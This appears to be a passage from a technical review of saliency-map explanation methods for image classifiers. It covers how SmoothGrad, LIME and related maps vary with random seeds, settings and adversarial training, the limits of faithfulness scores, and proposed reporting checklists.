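Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training can also have a drawback. They trained three versions of each network, keeping the other training settings the same: a standard one, an adversarially trained one, and one that combined adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. A small block near the start of the network does the smoothing by blurring the feature maps, mixing them and adding the result to the originals. They used images from FMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes).

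The comparison used 1,000 images from each set that all three versions labelled correctly. The Gini index measures how strongly a map concentrates its scores on a few pixels, with higher values for sparser maps. Relative Output Stability (ROS) compares the change in a map with the change in the network's output when the image changes slightly, and lower values are better. The table shows the results for plain gradient maps.

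| Images | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | standard | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| FMNIST | adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| FMNIST | adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
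| ImageNette | standard | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette | adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette | adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser in every case but worsened their ROS. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations of adversarially trained networks may fluctuate even when the output hardly changes, and they describe some of the maps as brittle. Feature-map smoothing improved ROS considerably on FMNIST and ImageNette but hardly at all on CIFAR-10, and ROS remained worse than for the standard network on all three datasets.

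This result need not contradict the SAM study, because ROS divides the relative change in the map by the change in the output. Suppose a small change to the image alters a standard network's map by 40 per cent and its output by 2 units, a ratio of 0.2 per unit. If the same change alters a robust network's map by 10 per cent and its output by 0.25 units, the ratio is 0.4. The robust network's map is steadier, but its ratio is worse because adversarial training has reduced the change in its output by a larger factor. Sparse maps may also have worse ratios, because a tiny change to a score near zero is large in relative terms.

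In a more direct test, Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images without changing the predictions and measured the SSIM between the maps before and after. The adversarially trained networks scored higher than the standard ones on all three datasets, and smoothing raised their scores further. This agrees with the SAM study's results for noisy images. Part of the gain may come from sparsity, however, because SSIM gives higher scores to maps with large flat areas.

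They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for the standard network, 2.99 for the adversarially trained one and 3.33 for the smoothed one. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. The students clearly preferred the maps of the two robust networks, but these ratings do not show whether a map is correct.

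None of these tests changed the settings of an explanation method. The noise test is still relevant to SmoothGrad, because it measures how much gradients vary between noisy images, and this variation causes SmoothGrad's sampling error. The test does not help predict results for LIME, and Bhusal and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to such methods.

### Why some robust networks have sparse maps

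The type of adversarial training also matters. The SAM study limited the length of the whole change, whereas Bhusal and colleagues limited how much each pixel value could change (an ℓ∞ limit). In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain why an ℓ∞ limit leads to sparse gradients.

Let *g* be the gradient of a function that an attacker wants to increase. If the attacker may change every pixel value by up to *ε*, the best small attack changes each one by *ε* in the direction of its gradient. The gain is *ε* times the sum of the absolute gradients, or *ε*‖*g*‖₁. If the length of the whole change is limited to *ε* instead, the gain is *ε* times the length of the gradient, or *ε*‖*g*‖₂.

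For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, so adversarial training that limits the perturbation's length penalizes both equally. Their absolute values add up to 7 and 5, so training with an ℓ∞ limit penalizes the first more and favors the second, which is nonzero at only one pixel.

Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks. As the amount of data and the width of the network grow and the attack limit shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier that, among those with the lowest possible error, minimises a combination of the average ‖*g*‖₁ and a measure of the network's complexity. The proof uses a training objective that matches ordinary adversarial training only for certain ways of measuring the error, though the two gave similar results in their experiments.

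The experiments also included two deeper networks, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit reduced the average ‖*g*‖₁ and increased the share of gradient values below fixed thresholds. That share would also rise if every value shrank, so it is weak evidence of sparsity on its own. Hoyer sparsity also increased, which is more informative because it does not depend on the overall size of the gradient.

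Training with a limit on length did not increase Hoyer sparsity. The SAM study's robust networks were trained this way, so their steadier SmoothGrad maps are unlikely to be a by-product of sparsity. A gradient that varies less near the image remains the better explanation. Like Bhusal and colleagues, Lunk and colleagues did not vary any explanation settings. They leave the effect of adversarial training on SmoothGrad and integrated gradients to future work.

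### Vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to set how much information each patch takes from the others. Tan and colleagues included a small transformer when they tested LIME with different seeds, but no one seems to have compared standard and adversarially trained transformers as the explanation settings change.

The closest evidence comes from attacks on the maps. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) compared several ways of training a ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNette, including adversarial training, and measured how far a small, deliberately chosen change to the image could alter a gradient map. Like Bhusal and colleagues, they link this sensitivity to the network's curvature. They also show, under idealised assumptions, that ordinary training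 with a larger learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) tends to reduce the curvature.

If this also holds for the networks in the SAM study, adversarial training is not the only way to get steadier SmoothGrad maps. Some of the difference between the standard GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 could then come from their training rather than their designs.

For transformers, people often use the attention weights as a saliency map, and the benefit of smoother training often disappears for these maps. In ordinary attention, the weights that a patch gives to all patches add up to 1. An attack can change the map more when the network can concentrate these weights, up to moving all the weight from one patch to another, and cannot change it at all when the network can only spread them evenly. A larger learning rate allows the weights to become more concentrated, so it can make attention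 maps easier to alter even as it steadies the gradients.

Replacing ordinary attention with a version whose weights don't have to add up to 1 restored the benefit. A transformer with a steady gradient map can therefore still have an unstable attention map, so anyone relying on a robust transformer's explanations should test the method they use.

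## Whether an unstable heatmap is a wrong one

The tests so far measure how alike two saliency maps are, not whether either is correct. Checking correctness directly would require knowing how the network reached its prediction, which nobody knows for a large image network. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that this also makes a surprising map hard to interpret, because a person cannot tell whether the explanation method failed or the network relies on something odd. Researchers therefore use substitute scores they can compute.

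### Three substitutes for correctness

Localisation error measures how badly a map picks out the main object in a photograph. In the usual version, the software draws a box around the pixels above a threshold. It counts an error if the overlap with a human-drawn box is less than half of the area the two boxes cover together.

Deletion needs no human-drawn box. The software sets the pixels to zero from highest score to lowest and records the class probability as it goes. As *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) explains, the deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, so lower is better. If the probability starts at 0.8 and falls in a straight line to zero over the first quarter of the pixels, the deletion score is 0.1. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a higher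 insertion score is better.

All three scores have known weaknesses. Localisation compares the map with a person's idea of the object, without checking it against the network. Sarpong and Commey describe a case where the map highlights the object but the network relies on something outside the box. Such a map gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about the network. On ImageNet, where the object is usually near the centre, a map with the same bright disc in the middle of every image would often score reasonably well.

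Deletion and insertion do query the network, but they use images with missing pixels, unlike the images it was trained on. The predicted probability may therefore drop because the image is unfamiliar rather than because important pixels are gone. Retraining the network on images with missing pixels avoids this problem, but the map is then tested on a different network from the one it explains.

Deletion and insertion scores can also contradict each other. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) ranked six explanation methods by both scores on 5,000 small photographs. On a standard ResNet-18, integrated gradients came first for deletion and last for insertion. The rank correlation between the two orders, calculated from the published rankings, is −0.83 for that network and −0.89 for a version trained on noisy images.

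Nielsen and colleagues propose a replacement test that repeatedly adds a small multiple of the map to the image and records how the network's accuracy falls. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. This is expected, because among small steps of the same length, one along the gradient changes a network's output the most. The test therefore measures how closely a map resembles the gradient, so it is fair only for someone who wants to know about tiny pixel changes.

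Deletion and insertion agree better in the SAM study, where LIME beat SmoothGrad on both scores for all four networks. The shape of the maps may be part of the reason, since LIME inserts whole superpixels and a network can probably recognise a patch of fur sooner than the same number of scattered pixels.

### How much the scores change for a single image

Bansal and colleagues computed all three scores for every map in their tests of SmoothGrad's sample count, the patch size, and the seeds of LIME and Meaningful Perturbation. For each image, they took the standard deviation of each score across the values of the setting, then averaged it over the 1,735 images. The table gives the mean localisation error and this average standard deviation for the standard networks.

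| Setting | GoogLeNet: mean | GoogLeNet: spread | ResNet-50: mean | ResNet-50: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad sample count | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Meaningful Perturbation seed | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| LIME seed | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Patch side, 52 to 54 pixels | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Patch side, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The spread averages 0.51 times the mean for the standard networks and 0.31 times for the robust ones. The paper says changing the patch by one pixel causes a spread of about 10 per cent of the mean. This appears to be a slip, because the spread is about 0.1 in absolute terms, or a quarter of the mean.

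If the study used the all-or-nothing version of localisation error, these spreads can be converted into rough shares of images. When one of three patch sizes gives a different result from the other two, the standard deviation for that image is about 0.5. An average of 0.1 would then mean that growing or shrinking the patch by a single pixel changed the result for roughly one image in five. By the same reasoning, results would have differed across the five LIME seeds for roughly a third of the images.

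A small change in the map can produce such a flip. The one-pixel patch maps had an average SSIM of 0.92 or more, but when the boxes overlap by close to one half, a slight shift is enough to move the overlap across that threshold. By contrast, LIME maps from different seeds had an SSIM of only 0.56 to 0.59 on the standard networks, but their insertion scores varied by only 6 to 8 per cent of the mean. This fits the earlier finding that LIME's strongest regions are steadier than the rest, because the first few regions inserted largely determine the score.

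Averaged over all the settings in the table, the spread for standard networks is about 15 per cent of the mean for insertion and 21 per cent for deletion. The effect of the settings on "accuracy" therefore depends heavily on which of the three scores a researcher chooses.

### Steadier scores on robust networks

Bansal and colleagues report that the scores vary 2.4 times less for the robust networks, averaged over all settings and scores. This average combines very different results. In the table, each number is the spread for the standard network divided by the spread for the robust one, averaged over the two designs. In the last two columns, each spread is first divided by the network's mean score.

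| Setting | Localisation | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion, relative to mean | Deletion, relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad sample count | 2.2 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Meaningful Perturbation seed | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Patch side, 52 to 54 pixels | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Patch side, 5 to 53 pixels | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| LIME seed | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

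For LIME, the advantage is small or absent, as it was when the maps themselves were compared.

The last two columns matter because deletion and insertion scores depend on how confident the network is. If one network gives every image half the probability another does, the areas under its curves are half as large, and so are the differences between them. For ResNet-50, the standard network's average confidence is 1.59 times that of the robust one. LIME's mean insertion score was 0.72 on the standard network and 0.45 on the robust one, which is also a ratio of 1.59. The lower score may therefore not be evidence that LIME's maps are worse on the robust network.

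Relative to the mean, LIME's insertion scores varied more between seeds on the robust networks than on the standard ones. Dividing by the mean hardly changes the overall average, however, which falls from 2.4 to 2.3. SmoothGrad's advantage grows, because its insertion scores were higher on the robust networks despite their lower confidence. The robust networks' lower confidence is therefore a problem for the LIME comparison but only a minor one for the general claim.

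Dividing by the mean is a crude correction, because confidence is not the only property of a network that affects these scores. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models of four inputs. One has the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both start at an output of 1, and a perfect explanation lists the weights. Removing the inputs in that order lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's average is 0.90, so its explanation gets the better score, but only because the model relies on fewer inputs.

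Edin and colleagues propose finding the lowest and highest average drop that any order of removal could produce, then reporting where the explanation falls between the two. Both explanations in the example then score 1. In tests on language models, the highest possible unadjusted score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same data. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compare unadjusted scores across models, including work on adversarial robustness, and warn that these studies' conclusions may be misleading.

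The search for the limits takes a lot of computation but is feasible for superpixels. With 50 regions and the beam width of 5 that they mostly used, it would take about 12,000 classifier runs per image. Applying the search to the SAM study's LIME maps would show whether the robust networks have any advantage there.

### Why the average over a dataset looks stable

Researchers usually publish one average score for a method over a whole dataset. Bansal and colleagues say in their abstract that these averages do not reflect how much the explanations of individual images change. Changes in the scores of individual images can cancel out in an average.

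Suppose a new seed changes the score of one image by a typical amount *τ*, up for some images and down for others. If these changes are independent, the average over *n* images changes by only about *τ*/√*n*. LIME's insertion score on the standard ResNet-50 has a spread of 0.042 for a single image, so the average over 1,735 images should vary by about 0.042/√1,735 ≈ 0.001 between seeds. A table with two decimal places would probably show 0.72 for every seed.

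A stable average is enough to decide which of two methods is better in general, but it doesn't make a single map of one X-ray reliable for the doctor reading it.

Some settings shift the scores of most images in the same direction, so averaging over images does not cancel the shifts. If finer superpixels lower the insertion score by 0.1 on every image, they also lower the average by 0.1.

In the SAM study, Bansal and colleagues computed LIME's average insertion score over the dataset for each seed and for each number of superpixels. The averages varied 130.5 times as much between numbers of superpixels as between seeds. They conclude that the number of superpixels has a far greater effect on correctness, which is true of dataset averages. But averaging divides the effect of the seed by about 42 and does not reduce a shift shared by all images. For a single image, the ratio may be nearer 130.5/42,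 or about 3.

This estimate assumes that a new seed affects each image independently and that changing the number of superpixels shifts every image equally. If either assumption fails, the true ratio is probably higher:

- A given seed may produce the same pattern of masks for every image with 50 superpixels. The errors of different images would then be partly related, and averaging would reduce them by less than a factor of 42.
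- Changing the number of superpixels may also raise some images' scores and lower others. The average hides that part of the effect, but it counts for a single image.

The figure of 130.5 is uncertain because it is based on the variation among only five seeds per network, so the ratio of 3 is also a rough estimate. Even so, a ratio of 3 suggests that for a single image the seed is a serious concern compared with the number of superpixels, whereas 130.5 would suggest that the seed can be ignored.

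The same adjustment changes the results for Meaningful Perturbation. The number of search steps had 74 times the effect of the seed on the dataset average, and the blur radius had 16.6 times. Dividing these ratios by 42 gives 1.8 and 0.4. The blur radius may therefore shift the dataset average less than a new seed changes the result for a single image, although it could still have large effects on individual images that don't show in the average.

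Averages also hide differences between trained networks. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training data, or which units were randomly switched off during training. Networks with almost the same accuracy could disagree about individual images, or agree on the class while their maps highlighted different evidence. Fixing the explanation's seed does not remove this variation.

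### What a difference between two maps proves

Two maps computed with different seeds but otherwise identical settings are estimates of the same target. If the maps differ, they cannot both equal the target, so at least one is wrong by the method's own standard. If they are a distance *D* apart, their distances from the target add up to at least *D*, so at least one map is off by *D*/2 or more. When the two errors are independent and average out to zero, the typical error of each map is *D*/√2.

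Two maps that agree can still be wrong, because they may share an error, such as the background haze that absolute values add to SmoothGrad or the shrinkage from LIME's penalty. A difference between two maps means that at least one is wrong only if there is a single correct map. Meaningful Perturbation can have several equally good solutions, as in the match example, and when it does, different masks from two seeds are not evidence that either is wrong.

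An error in a heatmap matters only if it affects the conclusion. If the dog's head ranks first with every seed but the order of twenty patches of grass changes from seed to seed, each map is inaccurate, but the errors don't affect the conclusion that the network relies mainly on the head.

Changing σ or the patch size changes the target, so two different maps can both be correct. It may seem that a faithfulness score could decide between them, but such scores come with settings of their own. One example is infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues that Sarpong and Commey review. The tester changes the image by random amounts *I* and compares the actual fall in the output with the fall that the map *φ* predicts:

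E[(*I*·*φ* − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)))²].

Lower infidelity is better. For the pixel with value 0.1 and *f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*), the score with the lowest infidelity is 0.84 if the test uses a noise scale of 0.1, and 0.69 if it uses 0.2. These are also SmoothGrad's targets at those noise scales. Each map scores best on the test that uses its own σ, so the test cannot show which σ is right. The user has to decide how wide a neighbourhood the explanation should cover.

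The same reasoning applies when two explanation methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods explaining the same prediction. They argue that this low correlation shows little until someone has checked that the methods explain the same output over the same features, compare the input with the same reference, and use enough samples. If a single method gives different rankings on repeated runs at fixed settings, that is a separate problem from disagreement between methods.

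### Stable maps that are useless

A map that gives every pixel the same score never changes with any setting and contains no information. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method that discards negative signals, is a more realistic example. It uses no random numbers and returns an identical map on every run. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps also stay much the same when random numbers replace the network's weights, or when the network has learned from randomly shuffled labels. SmoothGrad's maps vary with the seed, but they passed both tests by changing when the weights or labels were randomized, so in this comparison SmoothGrad reveals more about the network than the perfectly repeatable method does.

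Nielsen and colleagues say that a map that stays consistent when the image changes slightly may be useful, but that its consistency does not show how much the highlighted pixels matter to the network.

However, stability and accuracy do not have to conflict. According to Sarpong and Commey, Yeh and colleagues proved that smoothing a map over nearby images makes it more stable and, under certain conditions, does not increase its infidelity. The trade-off is between describing the network's behaviour at a single image and describing it across nearby images.

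Sensitivity to the seed is therefore good evidence that a heatmap is wrong, but stability is only weak evidence that it is right. Bansal and colleagues propose evaluating explanation methods by their sensitivity to settings. This is reasonable as a minimum requirement alongside tests that alter the network, but if methods were ranked by it, the constant map would come first.

### Fixing the seed

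Fixing the seed makes a map repeatable but no more accurate. It also removes the variation between runs, which is the only visible sign that the sample count is too low.

Someone who fixes the seed can still choose which one to use. In the earlier LIME example, two regions have targets of 0.03 and 0.02. The table shows the chance that at least one of several seeds ranks them in the wrong order.

| Masks per map | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 10 seeds | 20 seeds |
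|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21% | 70% | 91% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 51% | 76% | 94% |
| 5,000 | 0.6% | 3% | 6% | 12% |

At the LIME package's default of 1,000 masks, someone who wants the wrong ranking has a three in four chance of finding it within ten tries. If they stated the seed, the published map would be fully reproducible. A researcher can select in the same way without being dishonest, by rerunning LIME until the map "looks sensible". Dembinsky and colleagues warn that judging explanations by eye invites cherry-picking, and that developers who assess their own systems are prone to confirmation bias.

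Using more samples makes it much harder to get a convenient heatmap by picking the seed, as the bottom row shows. It does not help against picking a convenient σ or number of superpixels, because those choices change the quantity being estimated.

Someone can also manipulate an explanation by changing the classifier. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which Slack and colleagues trained a model that discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. That attack requires control over the model, whereas someone who controls only the explanation can still choose its seed or noise scale, which the software offers as ordinary options.

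### Choosing the sample count and showing the spread

The sample count is high enough when further runs no longer change the conclusion. A practical procedure is to run the method with two seeds, compare the feature of the map that matters (for example, the top three regions), and double the sample count if it differs between them.

Agreement between two runs is encouraging but not conclusive. With 500 masks in the example above, the two seeds agree 66 per cent of the time, and about 7 per cent of those agreements are on the wrong order. Five or ten seeds give a better check, and the user can average their maps. The software should average the raw scores and rescale only afterwards, because dividing each map by its own maximum first would put the maps on different scales.

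The same runs provide an error estimate for every region. Suppose five LIME runs give one region the scores 0.09, 0.11, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08, and another region 0.02, −0.01, 0.03, −0.02 and 0.01. The averages are 0.10 and 0.006, with 95 per cent margins of error of about 0.02 and 0.03. The first region clearly supports the class. The second could count for or against it, so colouring it red or blue in the heatmap would overstate the evidence. Leaving such regions grey, or printing a second map of the margins, would show readers which parts they can rely on.

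When a setting changes what the map estimates, separate maps for each value are more useful than an average across them. A researcher could show SmoothGrad at several noise scales, or LIME with 25, 50 and 100 superpixels, and say which findings hold in all of them. Choosing the range before seeing any maps prevents the researcher from dropping values that give inconvenient results.

### Reporting checklists

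The checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose has ten items:

1. the model and the exact output under explanation
2. what counts as a feature, and how the software scales, clips or smooths the map for display
3. the reference point
4. what it means for a feature to be absent, or how the method perturbs the image
5. the path or sampling design
6. which mathematical guarantees the method satisfies
7. the number of samples, the seeds, the variance and a check of convergence, where feasible
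8. the result of a test that randomises the weights or the labels
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known failures that could affect the study

Items 8 and 9 together would detect a constant map, which passes any stability test but fails a test that randomises the model's weights. An entry can be short. One worked example states that integrated gradients with 200 steps differs by less than 1 per cent from a reference with 2,000 steps.

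For a LIME map, the entries on settings might read: "Probability of 'match stick'; 50 SLIC superpixels, grey fill, cosine distance, kernel width 0.25; average of ten runs with 1,000 masks each, seeds 0 to 9; the same two regions ranked first and second in every run; repeated with 25 and 100 superpixels." These two or three lines answer most objections a sceptical reader could raise about the settings.

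The last part of that entry goes beyond the checklist, whose ten items don't cover how the researcher chose the settings, how many others they tried, or whether the conclusion holds at a different σ. A researcher could therefore report every item and still present the most convenient of twenty maps. The two researchers who wrote the checklist describe it as only a proposal, and no journal or standards body has to follow it.

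In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) suggest that every explanation method should come with a document describing its abilities, assumptions and limits, and they fill one in for LIME. They recommend stating whether each entry describes the theory, a particular implementation or both, because an implementation can lose properties that the theory guarantees. A fact sheet for LIME could record, for example, that the package's default distance for images differs from the one in the original paper. That would help everyone who uses the package, but the seeds, sample count and range of σ belong in the report of each study.
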